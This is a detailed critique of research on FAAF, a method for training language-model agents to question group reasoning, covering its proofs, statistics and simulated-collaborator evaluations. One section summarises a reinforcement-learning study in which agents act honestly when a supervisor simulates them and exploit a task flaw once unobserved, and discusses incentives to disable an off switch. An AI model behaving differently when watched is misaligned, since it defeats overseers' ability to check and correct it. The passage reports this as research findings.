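The proof assumes that the second choice is independent of the first, and that the only options are to keep the frictive state or to intervene. Independence means that $\pi(\phi \mid \phi, x)$ equals $\pi(\phi \mid x)$, but the lemma divides $\pi(\phi \mid x)$ by the probability of intervening. If the policy keeps the state with probability 0.2 and intervenes with probability 0.8, independence gives 0.2 and the lemma gives 0.25. The two values agree only if the policy is certain to intervene.

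The division matters because it introduces $f$ into a term that didn't contain it. The left side has one value for a given dialogue and description, but the right side varies with the intervention. That variation remains after the subtraction and becomes $R'$. If the term is given the value that independence implies, it cancels and the second margin disappears.

A second lemma replaces one policy's probabilities with the other's. It equates the average of a ratio under the intervention policy with the average of the corresponding ratio under the frictive-state policy. The derivation then treats the two ratios as equal for every example, which does not follow from their averages being equal. The proof also treats the best intervention policy as equal, on average, to the reference model, although training is mostly meant to make the policy differ from that model.

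Nath and colleagues also suggest, as future work, using the first lemma to decide when an agent should speak. The agent would stay silent if $\pi(\phi \mid x)/\pi(f \mid x)$ is close to 1 and intervene if it is far below 1. Besides the lemma's faulty proof, a further problem is that the ratio depends heavily on length. Descriptions in the DeliData training set average 33 tokens, while preferred interventions average 24. If each token had a probability of one half, the nine extra tokens would make the description 512 times less likely, and the agent would nearly always speak.

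### What the label assumes

Setting $\mathcal{P}(f_w \succ \phi \mid x) - \mathcal{P}(f_l \succ \phi \mid x)$ to 1 requires the first probability to be 1 and the second to be 0. People would then always choose the preferred intervention, $f_w$, over saying nothing and would never choose the rejected one, $f_l$. GPT-4o recorded only that $f_w$ scored higher than $f_l$, which is a weaker condition.

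The rejected interventions had a mean score of 6.01 out of 10 in the simulated Weights Task, so many were probably better than silence. If annotators would choose the preferred intervention over silence 90% of the time and the rejected one 60% of the time, the correct label would be 0.3. At $\beta = 10$, the margins should add up to 0.03, not 0.1. The proof of the second lemma instead assumes that people always prefer an intervention to the frictive state, which would make the label 0 if it held for both interventions in a pair.

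The later paper changes the objective to compare an intervention with another intervention, $f'$, instead of with the frictive state. This fits the recorded preferences much better. However, the new formula doesn't specify which policy $f'$ comes from, because it samples only one intervention and one frictive state.

### No opponent during training

In FAAF's game, the frictive-state policy searches for states in which the intervention policy performs badly. In training, however, every frictive state $\phi$ and every intervention comes from GPT-4o's annotations. Neither policy draws samples, so training doesn't search for difficult states, and rare conflicts are as rare in the loss as they are in the dataset.

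This undermines Nath and colleagues' claim, in the abstract of the version published at the ACL conference in July 2025, that the objective "decouples from data skew". In the earlier example, 95 labels favour "carry on" and five favour "ask why". If neither the transcript nor the description reveals the conflict, FAAF's best combined margin, like IPO's, is 90% of its target in favour of carrying on. If the description reveals the conflict, DPO and IPO can learn from it just as FAAF can, so the protection against skew comes from the annotation rather than the game.

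The loss also does not fix the balance between the two margins. At $\beta = 10$ it is zero if $R = 0.1$ and $R' = 0$, and also if $R = 0$ and $R' = 0.1$. It is even zero if $R = 5.1$ and $R' = -5$, although a model given only the dialogue would then have shifted its odds by a factor of 148 towards the rejected intervention.

Nath and colleagues' theorem that FAAF has a unique solution fails as stated. The proof gives each intervention one score with the description and another without it, and accounts for only one kind of change that doesn't affect the loss, which is adding a constant to every score in a set. Moving part of the margin from one set to the other doesn't affect the loss either. Since both sets of scores come from one network, extreme splits may be unlikely in practice, but the loss doesn't rule them out.

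### The vanishing-gradient lemma

*Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate* defends $R'$ with a different argument. Nath and colleagues start from the ordinary rule for conditional probability:

$$\log \pi_\theta(f \mid \phi, x) = \log \pi_\theta(f, \phi \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(\phi \mid x)$$

The last term is the log-probability of the description. It is the same for both interventions, so it cancels in $R$, and the lemma concludes that the frictive state's direct contribution to the gradient (the direction in which training adjusts the model) vanishes. To show that $R'$ restores it, they write the probability of an intervention given the dialogue alone as a sum over possible descriptions:

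$$\pi_\theta(f \mid x) = \sum_{\phi'} \pi_\theta(f \mid \phi', x)\,\pi_\theta(\phi' \mid x)$$

The probabilities of the descriptions now affect the two interventions differently, so they do not cancel. Nath and colleagues conclude that $R'$ helps the model learn what makes a frictive state important, and that $R$ alone would teach it only how to respond to one. They also describe $R'$ as a fallback that keeps moving the model towards the target when $R$ is insufficient, and compare it with methods such as DPO-Positive.

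The cancellation is narrower than the lemma's name suggests. It removes from $R$ only the training in how to write the description. The model still receives $\phi$ as input, so it can learn from $R$ alone to prefer different questions for different descriptions.

The second half of the argument depends on the sum over descriptions, which the training algorithm doesn't compute. The algorithm obtains $\pi_\theta(f \mid x)$ by giving the language model the dialogue followed directly by the intervention. The model can score this text without assigning a probability to any description, so $\pi_\theta(\phi' \mid x)$ is never calculated. Training on $R'$ may still improve the model's estimate of what a group believes, because all its outputs depend on the same parameters, but the lemma doesn't establish that it will.

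### A more practical case for two margins

A better reason to include $R'$ is that Nath and colleagues test every model on the dialogue alone, without GPT-4o's description of the frictive state. A model whose preference training always included a description may rely on it and do worse when it is missing. $R'$ trains the model to choose between interventions using only the dialogue, while $R$ lets it learn from cases where the beliefs are described.

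This kind of practice can't supply missing evidence, so $R'$ could help only where the transcript contains clues that the description has trained the model to detect.

In the doctoral dissertation *The Generative Friction Trilogy*, Nath (2026) calls FAAF "the first principled formulation" of how to learn friction interventions. The derivation justifies that description only for $R$, which on its own amounts to IPO with a better-informed prompt. Adding $R'$ is a design choice, much like the extra terms other researchers have added to DPO, and whether it helps has to be tested experimentally.

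The most informative experiment would compare FAAF with IPO on the same pairs and descriptions, with targets chosen separately for each method, because the two methods would then differ only in $R'$. A comparison with DPO is harder to interpret because DPO also lacks the finite target, so any improvement over DPO could come from that target, the second margin, or both.

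## Did the belief-conditioned objective generalise better than DPO?

In Nath and colleagues' results, GPT-4o preferred FAAF's interventions to DPO's on data like the training data, but the two methods were almost level on transcripts of real conversations. This supports a narrower claim than the one in their abstract, where they claim that FAAF outperforms its competitors in out-of-distribution generalisation.

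### The comparison

Nath and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on GPT-4o's preferred interventions to get the reference model, then trained it further with DPO, IPO, PPO or FAAF. They did this separately for the card puzzle and the simulated Weights Task.

All four methods used GPT-4o's descriptions of frictive states only in training. In the tests, each model received the conversation so far and general instructions about the task, then wrote its own account of what the participants believed, a rationale and an intervention.

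GPT-4o compared each intervention with one from the reference model. It rated both from 1 to 5 on seven qualities and chose an overall winner. Nath and colleagues ran each comparison in both orders because judges can favour an answer for its position. The table shows how often each method beat the reference model overall, with standard errors. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

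| Test set | PPO | IPO | DPO | FAAF | FAAF's lead over DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeliData | 68.9% ± 1.5 | 70.1% ± 1.4 | 70.8% ± 1.4 | 75.7% ± 1.4 | 4.9 ± 2.0 |
| Simulated Weights Task | 73.6% ± 1.5 | 83.0% ± 1.3 | 82.9% ± 1.3 | 91.5% ± 0.9 | 8.6 ± 1.6 |
| Original Weights Task (OOD) | 76.0% ± 4.3 | 82.0% ± 3.8 | 89.0% ± 3.1 | 90.9% ± 2.9 | 1.9 ± 4.2 |

A lead smaller than about twice its standard error could easily be due to chance. FAAF's leads on DeliData and the simulated Weights Task are larger than that, but its OOD lead is less than half of one standard error. The true OOD difference could plausibly be anywhere from 6 points in DPO's favour to 10 in FAAF's, so the results also don't show that FAAF's advantage disappears on human transcripts.

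The OOD sample was small. Nath and colleagues describe 500 prompts from the test sets, but the errors on the original transcripts imply about 50, each judged twice. FAAF's 90.9% matches 90 wins in 99 comparisons and DPO's 89.0% matches 89 in 100, so the whole OOD lead may be one extra win.

The standard errors may also be too small, because they seem to have been calculated as if the two judgements of each pair were independent. If swapping the order never changed GPT-4o's choice, the standard errors should be about 1.4 times as large. The lead on simulated conversations would still be clear, but the lead on DeliData would be borderline. However, a prompt-by-prompt comparison of FAAF and DPO might reduce the standard errors, since some prompts are harder than others for every model.

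### DPO's interventions were more actionable

The seven qualities give a more mixed picture of the OOD test. These are the win rates over the reference model, with standard errors of about 3 to 4 points:

| Quality | What GPT-4o rated | DPO | FAAF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actionability | Suggests concrete steps | 92.0% | 81.8% |
| Gold alignment | Resembles GPT-4o's own intervention | 82.0% | 84.8% |
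| Impact | Could change the group's reasoning | 89.0% | 90.9% |
| Rationale fit | Matches the reason given for it | 84.0% | 86.9% |
| Relevance | Addresses key issues or assumptions | 87.0% | 89.9% |
| Specificity | Identifies particular flaws or gaps | 89.0% | 88.9% |
| Thought-provoking | Encourages self-reflection | 79.0% | 90.9% |

Only two differences are large. DPO leads by 10.2 points on actionability and FAAF leads by 11.9 on provoking thought, and each lead is slightly more than twice its standard error. With seven comparisons, one difference of that size could be due to chance. FAAF led on both qualities in the simulated conversations, so DPO's advantage in actionability appeared only when the data changed.

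How much each quality matters depends on what a group needs. People unsure about the purple block can put it on the scale, so a concrete suggestion may help them more than an invitation to reflect. Groups working on the card puzzle can't turn the cards over while they talk, so they can only reflect.

A tie on a quality counts as a failure to beat the reference model. FAAF tied less often than the other methods on average, which would raise its win rates on individual qualities even if it lost as often as the others. The overall figures don't have this problem, because GPT-4o always chose a winner.

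### The reward model saw a larger difference

Nath and colleagues also compared FAAF directly with each rival method, using a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model to score the interventions. The intervention with the higher score won. FAAF beat DPO in 74.0% of comparisons on the original transcripts, with a standard error of 6.2 points. That corresponds to 37 wins in 50, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

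GPT-4o's results suggest a much closer contest. A win rate of 90.9% over the reference model means odds of 10 to 1, and DPO's 89.0% means odds of about 8.1 to 1. If GPT-4o's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the odds of FAAF beating DPO are 10 divided by 8.1, or 1.23 to 1, which is a win rate of 55%. The same calculation for the other test sets gives:

| Test set | FAAF against DPO, implied by GPT-4o's judgements | FAAF against DPO, reward model |
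|---|---|---|
| DeliData | 56% | 75.6% |
| Simulated Weights Task | 69% | 72.8% |
| Original Weights Task (OOD) | 55% | 74.0% |

Part of the disagreement may come from comparing both methods with a weak reference model. Suppose the reference model's intervention deserves 3 out of 10, DPO's deserves 6 and FAAF's deserves 7 on every prompt. DPO and FAAF would have identical win rates because both would beat the reference model every time, yet FAAF would win every direct comparison with DPO. GPT-4o's win rates could therefore miss a small but consistent advantage for FAAF.

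The two judges may also use different criteria. The reward model was trained on pairs that GPT-4o had written and ranked, so it is not an independent check on GPT-4o's rankings. It was probably less accurate on the original transcripts, which it had not seen, as the separate reward models in Lin and colleagues' tests were on new datasets. A reward model might also consistently give higher scores to some feature of FAAF's style that makes no difference to a group.

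PPO's results with this reward model are suspicious because PPO trained its language model to score highly on it, yet FAAF's interventions scored higher than PPO's in 75% to 82% of comparisons. One possible reason is that Nath and colleagues required outputs of 180 to 256 tokens during PPO training, although a typical preferred example has only about 70 to 80, including the description of beliefs and the rationale. A poor setup may explain the result better than any weakness of PPO, as with the early academic comparisons that Xu and colleagues criticised.

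### Removing one margin at a time

Nath and colleagues also trained versions of FAAF with only $R$, the margin that uses the description of beliefs, or only $R'$, the margin from the dialogue alone. The reward model compared each version with the same baselines, and the table gives the win rates against DPO and IPO.

| Test set | Opponent | $R'$ only | $R$ only | Both margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
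| DeliData | DPO | 74.0% | 73.2% | 75.6% |
| DeliData | IPO | 53.6% | 54.2% | 79.6% |
| Simulated Weights Task | DPO | 70.4% | 70.8% | 72.8% |
| Simulated Weights Task | IPO | 68.6% | 72.2% | 73.7% |
| Original Weights Task (OOD) | DPO | 76.0% | 72.0% | 74.0% |
| Original Weights Task (OOD) | IPO | 58.0% | 62.0% | 74.0% |

Removing either margin barely changed how often FAAF beat DPO. The version with only $R'$ beat DPO about as often as the full method did, even though its input during preference training had no description of beliefs and DPO's did. On this measure, conditioning on beliefs does not explain why FAAF did better than DPO.

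The strongest evidence for combining the margins comes from DeliData, where the full method beat IPO 79.6% of the time and the reduced versions beat it barely half the time. Nath and colleagues conclude that the combination is crucial. However, on the simulated Weights Task, adding $R'$ to $R$ raised the win rate against IPO by only 1.5 percentage points.

The DeliData figures are also hard to reconcile with each other. IPO looks much stronger than DPO against a reduced version of FAAF, but slightly weaker against the full version. This could happen if IPO's scores were very close to those of the reduced versions, so that a small improvement reversed many results. Comparing the full and reduced versions directly would have been more informative, but Nath and colleagues compared them only with other methods.

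On the original transcripts, the full method did better than the $R$-only version against all five opponents, but none of these differences is much larger than its error. The biggest was against the untrained Llama model, which the full method beat 84.0% of the time and the $R$-only version beat 68.0% of the time.

### Unequal training

The $R$-only version is essentially IPO, so it should roughly tie with the IPO baseline. It nearly did on DeliData, but it won 72.2% of comparisons on the simulated Weights Task. Something other than the form of the loss must have made a large difference there.

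Differences in the training settings are an obvious possible explanation for the results. Nath and colleagues trained DPO and IPO for 2,000 steps with 32 pairs per step, or 64,000 pairs in total. They trained FAAF for the same number of steps with 8 pairs per step, or 16,000 in total, and used a tenth of the learning rate, which controls the size of each update. They also tried four values of $\beta$ for FAAF but report no similar search for DPO or IPO.

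It isn't clear which method these differences favoured. More training could have helped DPO, but it could also have pushed DPO's unbounded margins too far, as the Olmo team found that stopping DPO early was important. FAAF's lead on the simulated conversations is therefore good evidence that one trained model scored better than another, but only weak evidence that its objective caused the lead.

### What changed in the OOD test

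For the out-of-distribution test, Nath and colleagues took models trained on simulated Weights Task conversations and gave them transcripts of the ten human groups. These transcripts are full of filler words, repetitions and fragments, whereas GPT-4o's simulated participants speak in tidy, well-punctuated sentences.

To measure the difference, Nath and colleagues converted 500 samples from each set into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. A similarity of 1 means two embeddings point in the same direction.

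| Text compared | Within simulated set | Within original set | Between sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogues | 0.870 | 0.610 | 0.581 |
| Interventions | 0.524 | 0.385 | 0.400 |

The simulated dialogues are much more alike than the human ones. Two human dialogues are only slightly more similar to each other than a human dialogue is to a simulated one, so much of the shift is from uniform conversations to varied ones. This shift is a useful test for a model trained on generated text.

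The interventions differ less, because GPT-4o wrote them for both sets. The card puzzle and the five blocks were also mostly the same in both sets. The test therefore shows whether a model can cope with messier conversations about a familiar problem, but provides little evidence about unfamiliar problems. In his dissertation, Nath writes that FAAF "generalizes to previously unseen collaborative settings", which goes beyond this evidence. A suitable test of that claim would be to train a model on the card puzzle and see whether it could help with the blocks.

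At least one OOD dialogue did go beyond the five blocks. The human participants also had to estimate the weights of "mystery blocks" from the pattern they had found. In Nath and colleagues' sample dialogue, a group correctly applies the pattern, reasoning that the first mystery block weighs 80 grams and the second must weigh 80 plus 50, or 130. The FAAF model generated an objection that the group was assuming the two blocks weigh the same, which nobody had suggested. The DPO model generated a question about whether the pattern might depend on the blocks' surface area or material. Nath and colleagues list the DPO response among their examples of misleading or off-topic friction, but the FAAF response is also based on a misreading of what the group believes.

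The "gold" intervention printed with this dialogue is about weighing the yellow block against the purple one. The same sentence appears with an example from the simulated set, so it may be a copying error in the paper. If GPT-4o received it during judging, the gold-alignment score for that dialogue would mean very little.

### Interventions that a group did not need

Another sample shows a problem that cannot be seen in the win rates. In a DeliData chat, the players agree on E and 5, a vowel and an odd number, which is the right answer. One of them asks whether they have talked for the required five minutes. FAAF's model still describes them as checking the rule in only one direction, and gives their mistake as failing to check whether even numbers have vowels behind them. The same misunderstanding, that even numbers need checking, might have led Ben to choose the 4.

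The DPO model also intervenes, asking the players to think of a case where an odd-numbered card has a vowel behind it. The question is unnecessary, but it at least supports their answer. This one example shows that a model can produce thought-provoking friction from a false account of what people believe, but it cannot show which method makes more mistakes of this kind. The test required an intervention at every chosen point, so models got no credit for recognising that a group was better left alone.

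The card-puzzle instructions also made the task easier by telling every model that people commonly forget to check whether odd-numbered cards have vowels. A model could therefore ask Ana and Ben about the 7 by following this hint, without working out that they had both overlooked that card.

### GPT-4o wrote the data and judged the results

GPT-4o generated the training pairs, wrote the gold interventions and chose the winners. Nath and colleagues tried to limit the resulting bias by having GPT-4o compare two interventions side by side and by using the reward model for a second evaluation. But a method that matches GPT-4o's preferences more closely could score well on both evaluations without being more useful to people. Nath and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee unbiased results.

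The human validation covered GPT-4o's interventions, not the trained models', so it cannot confirm that FAAF is better than DPO. The same two annotators also rated the interventions for reasoning, specificity and provoking thought, but they agreed poorly, with a kappa of 0.205 on DeliData and 0.004 on the Weights Task. Nath and colleagues suggest that these qualities may not be the best ones for collaborative dialogue, because detailed remarks can be redundant. It is therefore difficult to know what DPO's lead in actionability or FAAF's lead in provoking thought would mean for a group.

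A high win rate can also reflect a weak reference model rather than good interventions. Nath and colleagues attribute the higher win rates on the Weights Task partly to the reference model's poor handling of the task's vague dialogues. On the mystery-block dialogue, the reference model suggested only that the group might have misinterpreted the blocks again. DPO's win rate was 6 points higher on the human transcripts than on the simulated ones, but this could be because the reference model did worse on them, not because DPO improved.

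Nath and colleagues are more cautious about data skew in an appendix than in their abstract. They accept that a finite dataset will bias any model trained on it, including theirs, and claim only that combining the two margins reduces this bias. None of the tests varied the amount of skew, so they don't show whether combining the margins has this effect.

No human collaborators took part either. The recorded conversation continued unchanged after each intervention. Nath and colleagues defend this design because it gives every method the same dialogue history. If people responded, the conversations would diverge after the first intervention, and later interventions could no longer be compared in the same context.

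They also argue that the highest-scoring model is implicitly the one that stays closest to the course the participants took. This is an odd standard for friction, which is supposed to change that course when a group is going wrong. They accept that real performance remains an open question, and that answering it will take studies with live users or alternative continuations of the dialogue.

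## What happens when collaborators reinterpret or ignore the model?

In a live conversation, Ben might ignore a question about the 4, or take it as a hint to turn over every card. The tests on recorded transcripts could not capture either reaction. Nath and colleagues argue in *Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate*, which first appeared as *Let's Roleplay*, that DPO is badly suited to such reactions because it learns as if every intervention had its intended effect. They took the argument from reinforcement learning and tested it in simulated conversations.

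### When the chosen action is not the one that happens

A Markov decision process is a standard model of repeated choice. At each step an agent observes a state $s$, chooses an action $a$, receives a reward and moves to a new state. Its policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of choosing each action in each state. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, added a function $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$, the probability that action $a$ actually takes place in state $s$ when the agent follows policy $\pi$. This equals $\pi(a \mid s)$ in an ordinary process but can differ in a modified-action Markov decision process, for example because a supervisor blocks a dangerous move or a damaged robot arm fails to carry out the chosen one.

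Some learning algorithms take these changes into account and others ignore them. Evolution strategies, which try out whole policies and keep those that earn the most, do account for them. Q-learning does not. It estimates the value of each action from the Bellman optimality equation:

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\Big]$$

Here $R$ is the reward, $s'$ is the next state, and $\gamma$, which is below 1, discounts later rewards. The equation does not contain $P_A$, and its maximum assumes that the agent can carry out its highest-valued action at the next step. A learner that satisfies the equation therefore learns the policy that would be best if nobody interfered.

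Langlois and Everitt demonstrated this with an agent that can do a task in reality or in simulation. Doing the real task honestly earns a reward of 2, and exploiting a flaw in it earns 3. But a supervisor first simulates the agent's policy, and aborts the real task with a penalty of 3 if the agent exploits the flaw in simulation. In all 100 training runs, the agent trained with Q-learning chose the real task and tried to exploit the flaw in both settings, so the supervisor kept stopping it. Agents trained with evolution strategies behaved honestly in simulation and exploited the flaw in reality.

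Langlois and Everitt considered Q-learning arguably the better of the two, because it makes the flaw obvious to the supervisor. An agent that ignores interruptions also has no incentive to disable its off switch. In a friction agent, however, the same behaviour looks like a defect. *Discovering Agents* (2022), a paper on the causal modelling of agents, notes that ignoring how others may override one's decisions is generally suboptimal.

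Suppose an agent can either challenge Ben about the 4 card or ask the group what each card could prove. The numbers in this example are invented, and an intervention has no value if the group ignores it.

| Intervention | Value if the group takes it up | Chance that it does | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge Ben | 1.0 | 40% | 0.40 |
| Ask about each card | 0.7 | 90% | 0.63 |

An agent that ignored the group's reactions would challenge Ben, although asking about each card does more good on average. If the group took up both interventions equally often, the same agent would make the right choice.

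### Does the theorem single out DPO?

Nath and colleagues treat an intervention as the action and the collaborators as the source of the changes. If the agent intends $a'$ and the collaborators turn it into $a$ with probability $\pi^C(a \mid s, a')$, then

$$P_A(a \mid \pi, s) = \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s)\,\pi^C(a \mid s, a')$$

Nath and colleagues' theorem covers IPO, and a companion proposition covers DPO. Both start from the fact that the trained policy has the form $\pi(a \mid s) \propto \exp(Q(s,a)/\beta)$, where $Q$ satisfies a Bellman equation that does not contain $\pi^C$. They conclude that the policy is optimal only when interventions take effect unmodified.

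That conclusion is too strong, for a reason that Langlois and Everitt themselves give. If the change depends only on what the policy outputs in the current state, a designer can treat it as part of the environment, and Q-learning then learns to allow for it. This would work for Ben, who reacts only to what the agent says to him, because the agent's words can count as the action and his reaction as part of the next state. It would not work for Langlois and Everitt's supervisor, who looks at what the agent would do in a different state.

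DPO can also learn about Ben's reactions from its labels. GPT-4o based its scores on simulated replies, and its instructions allowed the group to reinterpret the intervention. In the example above, asking about each card would score higher than challenging Ben 54% of the time, lower 40% of the time, and the same 6% of the time. If ties were left out and the reference model gave the two options equal probability, DPO at $\beta = 0.1$ would favour asking by about 20 to 1. It would make the right choice without any term for $\pi^C$.

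This depends on whether the simulated replies resemble those the agent will later get and whether the scores are sound. An example from Nath and colleagues casts doubt on the scores. A group has already agreed to turn the U, the 3 and the 8 when the agent asks whether odd numbers also matter. This intervention received 10 out of 10, although the players repeat that they should check the 3 and keep the same three cards, which is a wrong answer because it includes the 8.

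The theorem also applies to FAAF. FAAF learns from the same fixed pairs, and neither its loss nor the formula for its best policy contains a term for collaborators' changes. Nath and colleagues note in their proof that any language model's policy can be written in terms of a $Q$ function for some reward, so having that form doesn't distinguish DPO from FAAF. Yet they write that FAAF "explicitly models how interlocutors reinterpret interventions". If FAAF does better with uncooperative groups, the reason must be something other than such modelling.

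### Letting the conversation continue

Nath and colleagues call their test a counterfactual roleplay evaluation. Different intervention agents start from the same situation, and the conversations diverge as the simulated group responds to each agent. The test then measures what happens to the group instead of how good a sentence looks to a judge.

Each task had 50 dialogues of 10 turns. Every agent was a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and separate copies of GPT-4o-mini played the participants. The card conversations opened with a human discussion from DeliData. In the Weights Task, the participants began with only the instructions and the weight of the red block.

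In the standard condition, participants could respond to the agent as they saw fit. In the resistant condition, they were prompted to pretend to accept each intervention while continuing with their original reasoning. Nath and colleagues call the resistant condition the MAMDP condition, but participants can reinterpret advice in both.

The training settings were more closely matched than in the earlier comparison on transcripts. DPO, IPO and FAAF all used $\beta = 0.1$ and the same learning rate, although FAAF's batches were half the size. That $\beta$ is surprising for FAAF, because its earlier version performed worse when $\beta$ was 5 or below. The behaviour-cloning agent was trained to imitate GPT-4o's interventions over whole conversations, without any rejected alternatives.

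The table gives the results for the card puzzle. Exact accuracy requires the right set of cards, and partial credit is DeliData's quarter-point scoring.

| Agent | Exact, standard | Exact, resistant | Partial credit, standard | Partial credit, resistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 35.5% | 28.3% | 0.806 | 0.702 |
| PPO | 40.9% | 38.2% | 0.767 | 0.763 |
| Behaviour cloning | 36.9% | 47.4% | 0.812 | 0.809 |
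| DPO | 41.8% | 42.8% | 0.831 | 0.794 |
| IPO | 35.2% | 39.1% | 0.825 | 0.774 |
| FAAF | 48.5% | 52.6% | 0.851 | 0.844 |

FAAF had the highest score in every column, and its lead over DPO in exact accuracy grew from 6.7 points to 9.8 under resistance. Nath and colleagues read this as support for their theorem and say that DPO and IPO show "degraded performance" once collaborators modify their actions.

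But exact accuracy rose under resistance, by 1 point for DPO and almost 4 for IPO. Their partial credit fell because the groups that got the puzzle wrong were further from the answer. Wrong answers in DPO's groups scored about 0.71 on average in the standard condition and 0.64 under resistance, while those in FAAF's groups went from 0.71 to 0.67. Behaviour cloning improved most under resistance and overtook DPO in exact accuracy, although the theorem does not predict this.

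### Did the participants resist?

The instruction to resist should have made participants change their minds less often. Nath and colleagues measured the share who switched their stance on at least one card from one turn to the next. When participants were told to resist, this share rose from 27.0% to 32.9% with FAAF and from 26.4% to 27.6% with DPO. It also rose with behaviour cloning and the reference model, and fell only with PPO and IPO.

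Nath and colleagues interpret FAAF's higher rate as a sign of reflection, because accuracy was also high. A simpler possibility is that the participants did not consistently follow the instruction to resist. The same prompt told them to consider the agent's suggestions critically and include them in their reasoning if relevant. The instruction was also absent on the last turn of the card puzzle, when they submitted their answers, so a participant could resist for nine turns and then take the advice.

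GPT-4o-mini may also have learned the answer in training, because the Wason task is famous. A participant that continued with its own reasoning might then reach the right cards regardless of the agent's messages. The main results include no groups without an agent, so they do not show how much any of the agents helped.

### How many independent results?

The reported standard errors for exact accuracy are about 1 percentage point. For a share near 42%, an error that small requires about 2,400 independent observations:

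$$n = \frac{p(1-p)}{\mathrm{SE}^2} = \frac{0.418 \times 0.582}{0.010^2} \approx 2{,}430$$

There were only 50 dialogues. With 10 turns and four or five participants each, they would give 2,000 to 2,500 observations, so Nath and colleagues may have counted each participant at each turn. These observations are not independent, because participants in a group influence each other and a stance at one turn usually carries over to the next.

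Nath and colleagues define exact accuracy by the group's final submission, but the averages of 41.8% and 48.5% can't be shares of 50 submissions, which would be multiples of 2%. The figures probably average over participants, turns or both. If they include earlier turns, they partly measure how soon a group found the answer.

With 50 independent dialogues, the standard error would be about 7 points for each accuracy and about 10 for the difference between two agents. FAAF's lead over DPO would then be 6.7 ± 9.9 points in the standard condition and 9.8 ± 9.9 under resistance, so either lead could easily be due to chance. Comparing the agents on each starting dialogue separately might give a clearer result, since some groups begin closer to the answer than others.

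### More agreement, more errors

In the Weights Task, GPT-4o read the conversations and listed which statements about the blocks all participants agreed on. Each cell below gives the standard result, then the resistant one.

| Agent | Agreed statements at the end | After a penalty for errors | Incorrect statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 4.27 → 3.92 | 3.57 → 3.49 | 12.4% → 9.9% |
| PPO | 3.78 → 5.16 | 3.25 → 4.50 | 7.0% → 13.4% |
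| Behaviour cloning | 5.24 → 4.17 | 4.81 → 3.84 | 9.4% → 6.5% |
| DPO | 5.71 → 5.76 | 4.91 → 5.33 | 16.6% → 8.4% |
| IPO | 3.82 → 4.16 | 3.29 → 3.64 | 14.0% → 6.2% |
| FAAF | 5.14 → 8.30 | 4.58 → 7.82 | 7.1% → 7.8% |

In the standard condition, the DPO groups agreed on more statements than the FAAF groups but made more than twice as many errors. Nath and colleagues describe this as fast agreement at the expense of correctness, and say that the FAAF groups preserved more correct statements. The middle column doesn't support the claim about correct statements, because DPO is still slightly ahead after the penalty. The error rate is an average over all turns, so some of the DPO groups' mistakes may have disappeared by the end.

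Resistance helped DPO here too, although the theorem would suggest the opposite. The DPO groups agreed on about as much as before, and their error rate halved.

The appendix's formula for this task divides the variation between dialogues by the square root of the number of turns. Treating the 50 dialogues as the independent units makes the standard errors about 3.2 times as large. With this correction, FAAF still has a lower error rate in the standard condition, by 9.5 ± 3.0 points, and still leads by 2.5 ± 1.0 agreed statements under resistance. The small differences in agreement in the standard condition do not survive the correction.

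Oddly, FAAF's groups agreed on far more when told to resist. Nath and colleagues suggest that participants who keep rephrasing the agent's claims gradually settle on shared beliefs. The increase may also come from how agreement was measured. The prompt told participants to pretend to accept the interventions, and GPT-4o counted whatever they explicitly stated or clearly agreed on, so pretended agreement could have been counted as common ground. This would help some agents more than others, since an intervention that asserts something about a block gives participants more to pretend to accept than an open question does.

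It is also unclear where the correct beliefs came from. The participants' published prompt gives the red block's weight but no scale readings. The participants could have guessed the other weights, invented measurements, or picked up hints from agents trained on conversations about the same five blocks. None of these would help a group with unfamiliar blocks.

FAAF's advantage over IPO may matter more than its advantage over DPO. In this experiment, IPO differed from FAAF mainly in lacking the second margin, which is calculated from the dialogue alone. In the Weights Task, FAAF's groups agreed on 1.3 ± 0.6 more statements than IPO's in the standard condition and 4.1 ± 0.9 more under resistance, using the corrected errors. Apart from the difference in batch size, this comparison is close to the one needed to isolate the second margin's effect, and the results support keeping that margin.

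### Training the collaborators instead

A group can also fail by accepting suggestions too readily. In *Learning "Partner-Aware" Collaborators in Multi-Party Collaboration*, Nath and Krishnaswamy (2025) give the example of a collaborator who plans to turn over only the U card, until an intervention agent suggests turning over the 8 as well. A naive collaborator would turn over both, while a good one would reject the suggestion and work out that the 9 matters.

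Their method, the Interruptible Collaborative Roleplayer (ICR), trains the collaborator and leaves the intervention agent alone. It uses PPO to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t U_t\Big] - \lambda_H D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_C(\cdot \mid s, a^I)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid s, a^I)\big] - \lambda_I D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_C(\cdot \mid s, a^I)\,\|\,\pi_C(\cdot \mid s^{\mathrm{CF}}, a^I)\big]$$

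The collaborator's policy is $\pi_C$, the intervention is $a^I$, and $U_t$ is the reward for progress on the task at turn $t$. The second term is the usual KL penalty. The third term is new and compares the collaborator's reply with the reply the same model would give in a counterfactual state $s^{\mathrm{CF}}$, where an extra instruction states that the intervention will definitely not improve its performance. The constants $\lambda_H$ and $\lambda_I$ set the strength of the two penalties.

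The comparison takes little computation. The model writes one reply under the ordinary prompt, then calculates how probable the same words would be with the extra instruction. Suppose it adopts a suggestion to turn the 4 with probability 0.8 under the ordinary prompt and 0.2 when told that the suggestion is useless. The divergence between the two distributions is $0.6 \ln 4 \approx 0.83$. It would be zero if the extra instruction made no difference.

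The penalty would be just as large if the suggestion were to turn the 7. Only the task reward, which favours supporting vowels and odd numbers, distinguishes good advice from bad. Nath and Krishnaswamy derive a bound under which the collaborator approaches the best possible policy as $\lambda_I$ grows, apart from an error term for the task. That term matters because a collaborator that ignored all advice would incur none of the new penalty. In their experiments with DeliData, training worked best at $\lambda_I = 0.2$. At 0.01 the collaborator had too little protection against misleading advice, and at 1.0 it prioritised consistency over solving the puzzle.

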